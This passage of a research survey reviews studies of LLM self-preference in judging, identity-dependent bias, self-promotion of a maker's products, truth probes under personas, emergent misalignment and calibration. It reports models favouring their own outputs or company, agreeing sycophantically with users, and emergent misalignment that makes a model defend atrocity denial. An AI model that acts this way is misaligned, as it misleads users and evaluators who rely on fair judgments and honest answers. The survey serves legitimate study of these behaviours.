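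Wataoka and colleagues then sorted the pairs by how much the two responses differed in perplexity. Four of the six models they could test favoured the more predictable response more strongly than people did. For these four, it made little difference whether one of the responses was the judge's own. A model's own text is usually the most predictable to it, so a general preference for predictable text would look like self-preference even if the judge had no representation of an author. However, they couldn't obtain perplexities from GPT-4, their most biased judge, so this explanation remains untested for that model.

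Predictability doesn't seem to fully explain self-preference. *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) compared how often judges wrongly favoured their own outputs with how often they wrongly favoured other models' outputs of similar perplexity. A ratio above 1 indicates self-preference. Among the most predictable quarter of outputs, the ratio was 1.48 on programming tasks but only 1.03 on health questions. On programming tasks it reached 1.88 for outputs that the judge identified as its own. This higher ratio may not show that recognition causes the bias, because St. Amand and colleagues found that models tend to claim whichever text seems better. A judge that overrates a program may therefore be more likely to claim it.

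Disguising authorship doesn't settle whether judges favor their own answers because they recognize them or because they find them more predictable, either. In *Mitigating Self-Preference by Authorship Obfuscation* (2025), replacing words in a judge's answer with synonyms lowered its self-preference. Judges that had not written the answers reacted less to the same changes, so a loss of quality can't explain the whole effect. The paper attributes the rest to weaker recognition. But the judge probably wouldn't have chosen those synonyms, so they also make the answer less predictable to that judge in particular, which could also explain the result.

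### Separating bias from quality

A model that judges answers may be right to prefer its own. On tasks with checkable answers, *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?* (2025) found that stronger models favoured their own answers more, largely because those answers were better. Harmful bias persisted, particularly on questions the judge had answered badly.

Even that remainder may not be self-preference. A judge that can't solve a problem may be unable to tell a right answer from a wrong one, whoever wrote them. Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, therefore replaced the judge's wrong answer with another model's wrong answer to the same question and repeated the comparison:

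self-preference = P(vote for own wrong answer) − P(vote for another model's wrong answer)

If a judge votes for its own wrong answer 40% of the time and for another model's 36% of the time, only the 4-point difference reflects a preference for itself. When Roytburg and colleagues applied this correction to the experiments of four earlier studies, the judges' uncertainty accounted for an average of 89.6% of the measured bias, and about half of the results were no longer statistically significant. On a reading test, for example, the bias of a small Llama 3.1 model fell from 33.5 points to −7.6. But a version of Gemma 2 still favoured itself by 22.9 points on open-ended requests, down from 43.5.

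Open-ended requests have no answer key, so researchers need another way to hold quality constant. Yang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges*, had GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro score responses by 20 other models to 100 requests. They treated two responses as equally good if their average scores were within 0.25 points on a ten-point scale. Each of the 20 models then judged such pairs in both orders, and the researchers computed

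β = ρ − ρ₀

Here ρ is how often the model chose its own response in both orders. The baseline ρ₀ is how often it chose a designated response in both orders when other models had written both. Eight models favoured themselves, nine favoured others, and three were near zero. LongCat-Flash-Chat favoured itself most strongly (0.741 − 0.434 = 0.307), and Claude Sonnet 4.5 favoured others most strongly (0.193 − 0.422 = −0.229).

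Subtracting the baseline can't fully remove general preferences for a style, although Yang and colleagues argue that it does. Each pair of responses by other models can enter the baseline twice, with a different response designated each time. The baseline is then half the share of pairs on which the judge gives the same verdict in both orders. Subtracting it corrects for judges that choose by position, but not for a judge that likes long, structured answers and also writes them. *Beyond the Surface* (2025) found that both the style of responses and the judge's post-training data affect self-preference. In the experiments by Yang and colleagues, having judges compare five qualities separately, such as accuracy and clarity, reduced the bias by 31.5% on average, perhaps because an appealing style then had less influence on the whole verdict.

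The direction of the bias also varies within one company's models. Three DeepSeek models of the same size scored −0.10, 0.02 and 0.23. If post-training creates a self-model that makes judges favour their own work, the effect isn't consistent across models.

### A shared taste for model-written text

Another method separates a judge's liking for its own text from a liking that all models share. Laurito and colleagues had five models describe products, research papers and films, and the same five models then chose between each description and one by a person. Żatuchin (2026), in *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text*, re-analysed the 21,828 valid choices with the equation

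yᵢⱼ = μ + aᵢ + bⱼ + γ[i = j] + eᵢⱼ

where yᵢⱼ is how often model j chose the text by model i over the human text. The term aᵢ captures how attractive model i's writing is to every judge, and bⱼ how much model j likes model-written text in general. The remaining preference for a model's own text is γ, which applies only when i and j are the same, and eᵢⱼ is noise.

The estimate of γ was 1.9 percentage points, with a 95% interval from −0.8 to 4.6. All five models shared a much larger preference for GPT-4's product descriptions, choosing them between 77% and 95% of the time, while people chose them 36% of the time. This is also a problem for the simplest version of the predictability explanation, because each model should find its own descriptions the most predictable. The models date from 2024 or earlier. Żatuchin runs a company that sells measurements of how AI systems describe brands, though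 the analysis uses public data.

Current models behave similarly on more realistic work. Epoch AI, a research group, tested six models, including Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, on tasks from its own work. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that the models preferred their own output to better human work. A shared taste for model-written text could explain this preference. Testing that explanation would require each model to judge the other models' output against the same human work.

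### Accepting corrections

Self-preference could do more harm when a model revises its own draft, because the model might reject valid corrections. Guey and Bougault (2026) tested this in *Self-Preference Is Weak or Absent in Verifiable Instruction-Following Revision*, using instructions that a program can check, such as writing in capital letters. They selected drafts that broke an instruction and, for each draft, found one edit that the program confirmed as a fix. The model that had written the draft then decided in the same conversation whether to accept the edit. A model from another family, which had not written the draft, also decided whether to accept it.

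Across 85 drafts from four model families, the models that wrote the drafts rejected 15.3% of the valid fixes, while other models rejected 20.4%. The writers were thus, if anything, slightly more willing to accept corrections (a difference of −5.1 percentage points, 95% interval −12.9 to +2.7). Guey and Bougault caution that the study can't exclude effects smaller than about 13 points.

The comparison also mixes authorship with differences in strictness between models. In all four families, the models that wrote the drafts rejected 13.7% to 17.5% of fixes, while the models that stood in as outsiders rejected 8.8% to 43.6%. Giving the draft to the same model in a new conversation would avoid this problem. The result still suggests that self-preference is weak when a task has a clear standard of correctness, at least in the mid-sized models tested.

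### When a label names the author

*Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (Chae, Kim and colleagues, 2026) separates authorship from writing most clearly, because the models in its experiment wrote nothing. Ten models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, each chose 20 ideas that would work well together from a list of 200 one-sentence ideas for a story. Each model did this 30 times. The models then rated all 300 selections on a seven-point scale for qualities such as originality and coherence. The ideas were worded the same in every selection, so style could not reveal which model had made it.

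Without labels, seven of the ten models rated their own selections higher on average. Kimi K2.6 favoured its own by 1.09 points, but nearly every other judge also rated its selections highly. The researchers adjusted for the quality of each model's selections and the severity of each judge, and they excluded two judges that gave almost everything similar ratings. The remaining self-preference was 0.003 points, with an interval from −0.05 to 0.06.

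The researchers then labelled selections of similar quality, sometimes falsely, as either "your own selection" or the work of "another language model". Calling a selection the judge's own raised its rating by 0.43 points, while the true source made no significant difference. All ten judges gave higher ratings under the label "your own". Compared with their ratings without labels, most judges rated work higher when it was labelled as their own and lower when it was labelled as another model's.

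Predictability can't explain this, because the judges rated identical selections. The names in the earlier experiment by Panickssery and colleagues could have influenced judges through a model's reputation, but these labels named no model. The result resembles ownership bias, in which a model trusts an answer more when the answer is presented as its own.

When Chae and colleagues repeated the experiment with research proposals, the label "your own" raised judges' ratings for novelty but lowered their ratings for feasibility. Judges may therefore be influenced by expectations about AI-written or self-written work, as well as by a general preference for themselves.

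### Telling a model that it is another model

Lehr, who led the essay experiments with GPT-4o, also changed the identity of the judge in *Extreme Self-Preference in Language Models* (Lehr, Cipperman and Banaji, 2025). The study included 72 experiments on eight models, with about 41,000 queries. Most of the experiments used a word-association task. The model received two names, such as GPT and Gemini, and a list of positive words like "peace" and negative words like "war", and wrote one of the names after each word. A score of 1 means the model always gave its own name to the positive words and the competitor's to the negative ones, and 0.5 means no preference.

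On the public websites, GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4 had preference scores between 0.87 and 0.98. Through the API, however, GPT-4o scored 0.51 and 0.53, showing almost no preference. The website apparently adds a system prompt identifying the model as ChatGPT, and the API doesn't. Without that prompt, GPT-4o seemed unable to identify itself. When asked which version of Claude it was, it answered Claude 2.0, although the question encouraged this mistake by assuming that it was Claude.

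This let the researchers assign each model an identity. They repeated the task after telling each model either its true name or that it was the competing model.

| Preference measured | Told its true identity | Told it was the competitor |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o: GPT over Gemini | 0.943 | 0.002 |
| GPT-4o: GPT over Claude | 0.912 | 0.004 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash: Gemini over GPT | 0.989 | 0.556 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash: Gemini over Claude | 0.895 | 0.118 |

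The preference reversed in three of the four comparisons and almost disappeared in the fourth. A false identity also weakened or reversed the preference in models from the Llama, Qwen, DeepSeek and Mistral families. The effect even appeared with "Kingo", a model the researchers had invented. Opinions of companies followed the same pattern. GPT-4o strongly favoured OpenAI over Google when told it was ChatGPT (0.979) and Google over OpenAI when told it was Gemini (0.100).

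Changing the identity a model is given tests for a self-model more directly than asking it to judge text. A model's own text and someone else's differ in quality, style and predictability, and any of these could produce a preference. In the identity test, the names, the words and the model's weights stay the same, and only the statement of who the model is changes. The result also counts against the simple explanation that OpenAI trained GPT-4o to speak well of ChatGPT, because GPT-4o should then have favoured that name under either identity.

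Mentioning a name isn't enough to produce the effect. The instruction "You are not ChatGPT" didn't make models favour ChatGPT, and often made them prefer the other model more strongly. Lehr and colleagues also argue that the models weren't just playing a role, because telling them to be neutral and unbiased barely changed the results. This argument is less convincing, because a model playing Gemini could still answer as it expects Gemini to answer, particularly when the task forces it to divide good and bad words between two names and the prompt gives it little other information.

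The effect was much smaller when models had other information. In one experiment, GPT-4o rated the safety of a medical chatbot on a seven-point scale. When told it was ChatGPT, it gave 4.77 to a chatbot built on GPT and 4.61 to one built on Gemini. When told it was Gemini, it gave the GPT chatbot 4.57 and the Gemini chatbot 5.12. The models significantly favoured the option associated with their assigned identity in 20 of 24 such tests, which also covered job candidates and security software.

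### Recommending the company's products

Assigned identity can therefore influence how a model rates products, but it may not explain the recommendations users ordinarily receive. *Self-Promotion in LLM Recommendations* (Dubash and Friedler, Haverford College, 2026) asked models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google to rank competing AI models for uses such as coding and mathematics, then compared the rankings with the ranked models' benchmark scores. On average, the models placed their own company's products 0.2 positions higher than the benchmarks justified, equivalent to moving a product up one place in every five rankings. OpenAI's models showed the strongest bias.

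Such a small bias could arise without the model representing itself. Its maker may have trained it on favourable descriptions of the maker's products, or it may simply have learned more about those products than about competitors'. Repeating the audit with a false identity in the system prompt would help to separate the possible causes. The bias would point to a representation of self if it followed the assigned identity, and to training data or rewards if it still favoured the real maker.

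### Which preference depends on a representation of self

Only a model's preference for its own name clearly depends on a representation of who it is. Its preference for its own text mostly doesn't, because that preference shrinks or disappears in blind comparisons once researchers account for quality, uncertainty and shared taste. Labeling a text "your own" can make a model prefer it even if the model didn't write it, and this effect does require the model to distinguish itself from others. Experiments with assigned identities show that such a representation can influence which products a model favors, but the Haverford audit doesn't establish that it causes the bias in ordinary recommendations.

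The name a model prefers is also easy to change. A single line in the prompt shifted the preference to a competitor's name or to the name of a model that doesn't exist, so the preference isn't fixed to the model's real name or maker. GPT-4o linked words such as "me" and "mine" to whichever name it was given. In a version of the task that used pronouns instead of names, it favoured "me" over "them" even without an assigned identity. Post-training may have created this favourable view of the speaker, but the model could also have learned it from human writing, since people tend to describe themselves favourably. As with ownership bias, testing a base model would help to show which explanation is right.

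## Whether a persona changes what the model represents as true

A single line in a prompt can change which company a model favours, but that doesn't show whether the line also changes what the model represents as true. For example, a model playing Aristotle will say that the Sun orbits the Earth. It may still represent this claim as false, or the role may change the representation too. Truth probes can help distinguish the two cases.

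If playing a character can change what a model represents as true, playing the Assistant might do so too, and the Assistant's overconfidence could be a form of belief. If characters change only what the model says, that overconfidence is more likely to be a style of speech.

### Playing people from the past

*When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* (Sturgeon, Africa and Black, 2026) studies models playing 15 characters from the past. Ten were real people, such as Charles Darwin and Marie Curie, and five were types, such as a Victorian spiritualist. For each character, the researchers generated 120 "era-believed" statements, which are false but were widely accepted at the time, such as "The luminiferous aether transmits light waves". They also generated 120 "era-false" statements, which cover similar topics but which the character would have rejected. Both kinds are false, so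 a model that treats them differently is responding to something other than their truth.

The simplest methods of creating a character were a system prompt, a list of up to 32 questions and answers about the character's life, and fine-tuning on 300 answers in character. Llama 3.3 (70 billion parameters) outwardly took on the character's identity in every test with a system prompt and in 98% of tests after fine-tuning.

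The researchers trained truth probes on 1,600 plain factual statements, half of them true. Raw probe scores aren't comparable between models, because fine-tuning and chat formatting can move all the scores up or down. They therefore put each score p(s) on a common scale:

z(s) = (p(s) − m_F) / (m_T − m_F)

Here m_F is the average score of known false statements, and m_T is the average score of known true ones. A z of 0 is typical of a false statement and a z of 1 is typical of a true one. For example, if false statements average −2 and true ones average +2, a statement with a raw score of −1 has a z of 0.25. The effect of training on a false claim is the change in z.

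Two further tests measured behaviour. In one, the researchers presented a claim as the model's own statement, replied that many experts disagreed, and recorded how often the model defended it. In the other, they asked a question whose answer depended on the claim and recorded how often the model reasoned as if the claim were true.

### Deeper ways to change a character

Sturgeon and colleagues also tested two kinds of training that might change a model more deeply. One is the method from *Open Character Training* (Maiya, Bartsch and colleagues, 2025), which is designed to give the Assistant a new personality. The researchers first write a constitution of about ten first-person statements about the character. A teacher model answers prompts while following the constitution, and the model in training answers the same prompts without it. DPO then trains the model to answer more like the teacher.

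In the final stage, the model stays in character and writes 10,000 reflections on itself, such as an encyclopedia-style biography, and 2,000 conversations with a copy of itself. It then trains on this text. Maiya and colleagues found that the resulting characters resisted attempts to make the model drop its role better than prompted or steered characters did. The method is useful here because developers make the Assistant in a similar way, using preference training and a good deal of text in which the character describes itself.

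The other kind of training produces emergent misalignment, in which fine-tuning on a narrow set of harmful answers makes a model malicious in unrelated situations. Beckmann and Butlin say that Betley discovered it by chance, after training a model on insecure code for another experiment and then asking it about its alignment. They argue that the model can already produce an evil character, and that it is easier for training to move the model along an existing persona vector than to teach it the narrow habit alone.

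Sturgeon and colleagues produced the effect with bad medical advice. This version of Llama gave misaligned answers to only 6% of open-ended questions. Because the model wasn't playing a historical figure, they tested it on false claims in 13 categories, from Holocaust denial to simple geography.

| Training given to Llama 3.3 70B | Shift of false claims towards "true" | Claims defended | Claims used in later reasoning |
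|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning on answers in character | +0.05 | 14% | 35% |
| Open Character Training | +0.12 | 62% | 70% |
| Emergent misalignment | +0.28 | 56% | 82% |

After ordinary fine-tuning, the model spoke fluently as Darwin but usually gave up Darwin's mistaken beliefs when challenged, often while still in character. It defended 65% of the true statements that the characters would have accepted, so it wasn't yielding to every objection. Sturgeon and colleagues conclude that role-play is shallow, that emergent misalignment changes the model's worldview, and that Open Character Training is somewhere in between.

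The amount of training doesn't explain the difference. When the researchers trained Llama to play Ada Lovelace with as many examples as they had used for emergent misalignment, the probe scores of her false beliefs moved by +0.17, compared with +0.44 for the misaligned claims. The model defended 3% of Lovelace's claims and 46% of the misaligned ones. The probe score of a false claim can therefore change noticeably without the model becoming committed to the claim.

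### Reading the comparison with care

The figures in the table don't all cover the same categories. The +0.28 covers only the two that moved most, denying historical atrocities and praising those responsible. Across all 13 categories, the average shift in Llama was about +0.11, and simple factual claims hardly moved. The 56% defence rate covers every category. The misaligned model defended even ordinary factual errors at a high rate, although those errors had not moved towards "true" on the probe. Sturgeon and colleagues interpret the behavioural result as general rigidity.

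Direct training could explain only part of this rigidity. The model was trained on examples of an assistant giving bad advice without hesitation, so it may have learned to stand by false statements in general. But a model that never backed down would defend true statements as often as false ones, and the misaligned Llama defended 56% of the false claims but only 35% of ordinary truths.

The +0.12 for Open Character Training is also a different quantity, the shift of era-believed statements minus the shift of era-false ones, measured at an earlier layer than the other results. A fairer comparison uses this difference at the same late layer for both kinds of character training. In Llama, the contrast holds up, with +0.20 for Open Character Training and −0.03 for ordinary fine-tuning. In the smaller Qwen 3 model (8 billion weights), the difference was only +0.09 for Open Character Training against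 +0.05 for ordinary fine-tuning.

Open Character Training gives the best behavioural evidence of a character with its own beliefs, because its effect was selective. After this training, Llama defended 62% of the claims the character would have believed but only 13.5% of those the character would have rejected. It also denied modern scientific truths 37.5 percentage points more often than before. Emergent misalignment shifted the probe results more on some topics, but its effect on behaviour was much less selective.

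Ordinary role-play had some internal effect too. A system prompt lowered Llama's raw probe scores for every kind of statement, even obviously true ones, but least for the character's own beliefs. Scores fell by 0.91 for era-believed statements and 1.88 for era-false ones. Part of this gap comes from having extra text in the prompt. Unrelated encyclopedia facts also produced a gap in Llama, but it was less than half as large as the one produced by facts about the character.

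### Directions that follow the conversation

Other experiments found much larger changes without any training. Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*, gave Gemma 3 (27 billion weights) yes-or-no questions with each possible answer and recorded its internal state at the word "Yes" or "No". They fitted a probe for factual answers and measured how well it separated right from wrong:

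margin = Σᵢ [φ(qᵢ, aᵢ⁺) − φ(qᵢ, aᵢ⁻)]

where φ is the probe's score for question qᵢ followed by the factual answer aᵢ⁺ or the non-factual answer aᵢ⁻. The margin is positive when factual answers score higher and negative when the order has reversed.

The researchers began with a prompt announcing that it was "opposite day", followed by two examples of deliberately wrong answers. The margin became negative, meaning the probe scored wrong answers higher than correct ones. The probe might only have learned to detect the reply the model was supposed to give. To rule this out, they retrained it with opposite-day examples included, so that it had to identify factual answers whether or not the prompt asked for reversed ones.

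The improved probe still reversed over longer conversations. In one, the chatbot came to describe itself as conscious. In another, it explained the spiritual power of chakras and eventually called itself a god. The margin for questions on those topics became negative, while the margin for general science questions stayed roughly the same. The model's accuracy on questions about chakras also fell from 78% to 0%, but its accuracy on general facts was still 95%.

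Replaying a conversation written by another model had much the same effect on Gemma as a conversation in which Gemma wrote the replies itself. When two copies of a model argued in a script about whether they were conscious, the representation switched depending on which side was speaking. Science fiction stories had much weaker effects, even one about a language model that becomes conscious. Lampinen and colleagues therefore interpret the changes as role-play rather than changes in belief. Because they recorded the states after the answer had appeared, they couldn't test whether these representations cause the model's answers.

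### A preference direction shared by different characters

Gilg, Beckmann and colleagues (2026), in *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models*, found that preferences similarly depend on character. They had Gemma 3 choose between pairs of tasks from a pool of 6,000, calculated from the choices how much it favoured each task, and trained a probe to predict these values from its internal states. On new tasks, the predictions correlated with the measured values at r = 0.87. Steering Gemma along the probe's direction, towards one task and away from the other, moved its chance of choosing the former from about 1% to about 99%. Steering along random directions had no effect.

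The probe was trained on the default Assistant but also worked for other characters. When Gemma acted as the Assistant, the probe scored harmless replies 4.52 points above harmful ones. When a prompt made Gemma an evil character, it scored harmful replies 1.15 points above harmless ones. A control probe, trained on a separate model that only encodes the content of text, did not show this reversal. Across tasks, the evil character's preferences correlated slightly negatively with the Assistant's (r = −0.15), but the Assistant's probe still predicted them with a correlation of +0.24.

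This counts against a self-model with its own machinery for preferences, since the Assistant seems to share part of that machinery with the characters it can play. Gilg and colleagues also found no common set of preferences underlying all the characters, which one might expect to find if a single hidden agent were playing them all. But the sharing is limited. In a larger Qwen model, the score difference between harmful and harmless replies shrank under the evil prompt but didn't reverse, and a probe trained on the Assistant was almost uninformative about a version fine-tuned to be sadistic.

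The same preference direction separated true statements from false ones. In Gemma, true statements scored about 1.9 standard deviations higher than false ones, and a prompt describing a compulsive liar reversed the difference to −1.84. This is limited evidence about belief because a liar, unlike the Assistant, prefers to say false things, so a preference direction should reverse even if the model still represents the same statements as true. The control model's probe also reversed when the prompt contained an instruction to lie, which suggests that the wording of the prompt is enough to produce the effect.

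### Why the results differ

Sturgeon and colleagues found that a prompt barely changes what a model represents as true, while Lampinen and colleagues found that a conversation can reverse it. Beckmann and Butlin discuss both results and distinguish personas from roles. A persona is a stable character with its own beliefs and values, to which the model tends to return. They count the Assistant and the evil character of emergent misalignment as personas. On their account, Darwin is only a role that the Assistant plays, so the Assistant's view of the facts doesn't change.

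This explanation fits the contrast between role-play and emergent misalignment but accounts less well for the other experiments. "Opposite day" isn't a persona, yet it reversed the first version of the factuality probe. Open Character Training made the historical characters more than shallow roles, at least in Llama. A character's depth may depend more on how it was trained than on which character it is.

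Another possible explanation is that Sturgeon and colleagues placed their statements in the user's turn, whereas Lampinen and colleagues examined answers in the Assistant's turn. Beckmann and Butlin have some evidence that this difference could matter. They replayed a conversation in which Qwen 3 gradually began speaking as a conscious being, and used activation capping to keep the model near the Assistant persona while it wrote its replies. This hardly changed its position on the Assistant Axis during the user's turns. They conclude that a persona is active only while the model is writing, and that the model uses the same axis to represent the user when reading the user's messages.

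To test how the persona carries over from one reply to the next, they then edited the internal states stored from earlier replies. Qwen called itself a "ghost in the machine" in all ten attempts without the edit, and a language model every time with it.

A probe applied to the user's turn might therefore miss the persona's beliefs. But the choice of turn alone can't explain the disagreement, because Sturgeon and colleagues report much the same results when they put the statements in the Assistant's turn, and the liar prompt reversed Gemma's scores in the user's turn as well.

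The content of the earlier text may matter more. In the conversation about chakras, the chatbot had already made the kind of claim the questions were about. The prompts for Darwin described his life, manner and knowledge but mostly didn't state his mistaken beliefs. A model may change how it represents a claim that the conversation has treated as settled, without doing the same for everything the character would believe. The difference between probes probably also contributes, since a probe trained on "Yes" and "No" will partly detect which reply fits the conversation, while one trained on standalone statements is less likely to.

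One could test this by having the model, playing Darwin, defend several of his mistaken beliefs over a long conversation, and applying both probes to those beliefs and his other beliefs before and after. If the probe results changed only for the beliefs he defended, the cause would be the content of the conversation. If they also changed for his other beliefs, the character itself would be changing what the model represents as true.

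### Whose belief a probe measures

Beckmann and Butlin add a philosophical difficulty, because a changed representation could mean either that a believer has changed its mind or that a different believer has taken over. They defend three candidates for the thing that has beliefs:

- The model as it runs in one conversation, which keeps its identity even if its character changes.
- One persona within one conversation, so that a complete change of persona brings in a new mind.
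- One persona across all conversations with the same model, identified with the machinery that produces it.

The main argument for the first candidate is continuity, since the internal states stored from earlier text remain available after a change of persona, much as a person keeps memories after a change of personality. The argument for the other two is coherence. A conversation that begins with the Assistant and ends with an evil character contains contradictory beliefs and values, and each persona's behavior is easier to predict than behavior across the whole conversation. Beckmann and Butlin don't choose among the three.

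What it would mean to correct the Assistant's overconfidence depends on whether the believer is the model in a conversation or the persona. If it is the model, steering it away from the Assistant changes that believer's confidence. If it is the persona, the same steering may replace an overconfident believer with a different one.

### What truth probes may be measuring instead

A truth probe may respond to how plausible a statement sounds. Llama's era-believed statements averaged 0.43 on the calibrated scale after fine-tuning, a rise of 0.05, so they must have averaged about 0.38 before it. Llama answers modern questions correctly, so this starting score is unlikely to mean that it partly believes in the aether. More likely, the probe responds partly to the fact that many old texts confidently assert such claims. Measuring the shift removes this starting level, but training on a character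 could still make old-fashioned claims seem more plausible without making the model believe them.

A probe might also detect what the character is expected to say. To check this, Sturgeon and colleagues trained a second probe to tell era-believed statements from era-false ones. It was right 95% of the time, but its direction was unrelated to the truth direction (cosine similarity −0.003). When they removed the second probe's direction from Llama's states after Open Character Training, 61% of the effect remained, so the effect isn't only a prediction of the character's opinions.

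*The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues, 2026) gives more reason for caution about whether truth probes track expected speech. Using the same Llama model, the researchers trained probes on five kinds of truth, including definitions, scientific facts and facts about fictional worlds. Probes trained on one kind usually worked on the others. The researchers then asked the model to pretend to be a dishonest person, and labelled false statements as expected and true ones as violations. With these labels, a probe that tracked only objective truth would have an AUROC near 0, and one that tracked only expected speech would have an AUROC near 1. The probes trained on ordinary truths scored about 0.55, close to chance, so they apparently don't reliably track either one when the model is pretending.

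A probe trained on all the datasets together worked well on every one. Ying and colleagues conclude that models have some truth directions that apply almost everywhere and others that apply only in particular settings, and that an ordinary probe finds a mixture of the two. This could explain why a probe's output can reverse in one conversation while the model still represents the truth along another direction. However, steering along the specific directions improved the model's answers, while steering along the general one slightly worsened them. The model may therefore make little use of the general direction, even though it tracks truth most reliably.

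Fine-tuning can also rotate the truth direction, so a probe trained beforehand may no longer align with it. In Llama, the truth directions before and after emergent misalignment had a cosine similarity of 0.58. The similarity was 0.40 after Open Character Training and 0.82 at the same layer after ordinary character fine-tuning. Sturgeon and colleagues therefore retrained the probe for each fine-tuned model, but retraining also changes the scale of the probe's scores.

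For emergent misalignment, going back to the original probe and scale made the effect larger, raising the shift for claims denying atrocities from +0.29 to +0.48. Open Character Training gave less stable results. The advantage of era-believed statements was +0.20 with a retrained probe, +0.04 with the original probe and scale, and +0.39 with the original direction and a new scale. Each estimate is positive, so the direction of the effect is fairly secure, but its size depends heavily on the method.

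### What making the Assistant changed

All of these experiments on characters began with a post-trained model, so they show what happens when a model that is already the Assistant plays or is trained to become someone else. They don't show whether creating the Assistant changed what the base model represented as true. Testing that requires comparing models before and after post-training.

*How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs* (Du, Li and colleagues, 2025) compared base, SFT and fully post-trained versions of Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B, and found that their truth directions were very similar. On statements about which country a city is in, a probe trained on the base Llama's states classified the post-trained model's states with 95.9% accuracy, slightly better than the post-trained model's own probe (94.7%). Steering the post-trained model with the base model's truth direction also changed its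 true-or-false answers about as well as steering with its own.

The same researchers found that post-training greatly changed the refusal direction. Adding the post-trained Llama's refusal direction made it refuse every harmless request in the test, while adding the base model's direction made it refuse only 8%. Post-training therefore seems to have greatly changed how the model represents refusal while preserving how it represents plain facts. Laubrock's finding that probes worked almost perfectly before and after post-training is consistent with this. Training the model to be the Assistant may have changed the truth direction less than later training in a new character does, though the studies used different models and probes.

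The results differ when the user's opinion is involved. Ying and colleagues collected cases in which a model abandoned its answer to agree with a user who claimed expertise. Probes trained on ordinary truths detected this kind of lying with an AUROC of 0.74 in the base version of the 70-billion-parameter Llama but only 0.62 in the post-trained version. Other Llama and Qwen models showed the same pattern. Post-training apparently made the models' internal representation of agreeing with a user less like that of saying something false. Rewards for pleasing users could produce this change directly, but an accommodating Assistant persona could also produce it, so the result doesn't favour either explanation.

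These comparisons use unattributed statements or answers that follow the user, so they don't show whether a model represents a claim as truer because the Assistant made it. Ownership bias would have this effect if it influenced the model's beliefs. The calibrated scale, as Sturgeon and colleagues use it, can't show this either, because it removes any overall rise or fall in scores caused by chat formatting. A better test would keep a false claim in the Assistant's turn, tell the model in half the trials that another model had written it, and compare the probe's scores. Since the formatting would be the same in both conditions, a higher score for the model's own claim would be evidence that authorship affects what it represents as true.

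## Whether the traits can be separated from ability

Developers would like a model to be less overconfident and less attached to its first answer without being less capable. That is possible only if these traits can be separated from ability. A trait is separable if one intervention can change it without changing accuracy, and another can change accuracy without changing the trait.

The first part is easy to achieve and provides little evidence about what causes the trait. A developer can make every probability less extreme by dividing the model's raw scores for the possible answers by a constant, as in the latitude experiments. The highest-scoring answer stays the same, so accuracy can't change. Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026) found in *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* that dividing GPT-4o's scores by 4.1 reduced its expected calibration error (ECE)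 to 0.046 on multiple-choice factual questions. The division involves no representation of a self, and it would lower confidence whether a self-model or a reward had raised it. An intervention is evidence for a self-model only if it acts on the model's representation of itself and leaves other sources of confidence alone.

The second part matters because a trait could be a side effect of ability. For example, greater confidence is justified in a more accurate model. If a trait always rose with accuracy, it might be impossible to remove without also reducing accuracy.

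### Whether good calibration survives post-training

Post-training makes a model's probabilities too extreme, but it may not erase the information that good calibration needs. Tan, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *BaseCal*, tested this by letting the base model do the scoring. The post-trained model writes an answer, the base model reads the same question and answer, and the confidence is the average probability that the base model gives to the answer's tokens:

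c = (1/n) Σₜ P_base(yₜ | x, y₁ … yₜ₋₁)

where x is the question and y₁ to yₙ are the tokens of the answer. A second version needs only the base model's output layer. A linear map turns the post-trained model's final internal state h into an estimate of the base model's state, Wh + b, and the output layer converts that into probabilities. Tan and colleagues fitted the map by having both models read the same text, without telling it which answers were right.

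The table gives the ECE on TriviaQA, a set of general-knowledge questions.

| Post-trained model | Its own probabilities | Base model scores the answer | Linear map |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.173 | 0.031 | 0.039 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 0.341 | 0.112 | 0.139 |
| Olmo 2 7B | 0.212 | 0.027 | 0.031 |

The linear map is the more informative result because it can only recombine what is already in the post-trained model's state. Much of the information behind the base model's calibration must therefore still be there. Huang and colleagues found that agreement between a post-trained model's repeated answers no longer separated right answers from wrong ones. That information may still have been in the model's state, even though its answers no longer showed it.

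On TriviaQA, though, Tan and colleagues found that dividing the scores by a single constant, chosen using labelled answers, worked about as well as the map. Much of the damage may therefore be the uniform sharpening that Xiao and colleagues found. The constant transferred badly to other datasets, where Llama's ECE was 0.089 worse on average, while the map did equally well on datasets it had not seen. Even the base model's confidence only reduced Llama's ECE from 0.526 to 0.296 on another dataset, SQuAD.

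Results from Olmo 2's post-training stages suggest that overconfidence isn't a single trait. The expected calibration error (ECE) of the model's token probabilities rose from 0.163 after SFT to 0.196 after DPO and 0.212 after RL, while the ECE of its stated confidence fell from 0.300 to 0.227 and then 0.205. A self-model that simply made the model more confident should have moved both in the same direction. But Tan and colleagues attribute the high early error in stated confidence to weak instruction-following, which could hide such an effect.

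BaseCal changes only the confidence score shown beside each answer, not the model or its answers, so it can't lower accuracy. Its success doesn't favour either explanation of overconfidence, the rewards or the training as the Assistant, because the base model has had neither.

### Repairing calibration by training

Changing the model itself is a stricter test. In *Know When You're Wrong*, Xie, Liu and Yao (2026) started with a Qwen 3 model with 4 billion weights, which its developers had already post-trained, finishing with RL. They trained one copy further with SFT, one with DPO and one with GRPO, a common form of RL. All three copies used the same data from seven tasks, including reading comprehension, school mathematics and general knowledge. For classification tasks, they measured confidence as the probability the model gave to its chosen label. For the other tasks, the model answered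 and then judged whether its answer was correct, and they measured confidence as the probability of "yes" relative to "no".

| Version | Accuracy | ECE | AUROC for right against wrong answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before further training | 78.2% | 0.163 | 0.806 |
| SFT | 82.0% | 0.034 | 0.879 |
| GRPO | 80.6% | 0.135 | 0.809 |
| DPO | 81.3% | 0.117 | 0.785 |

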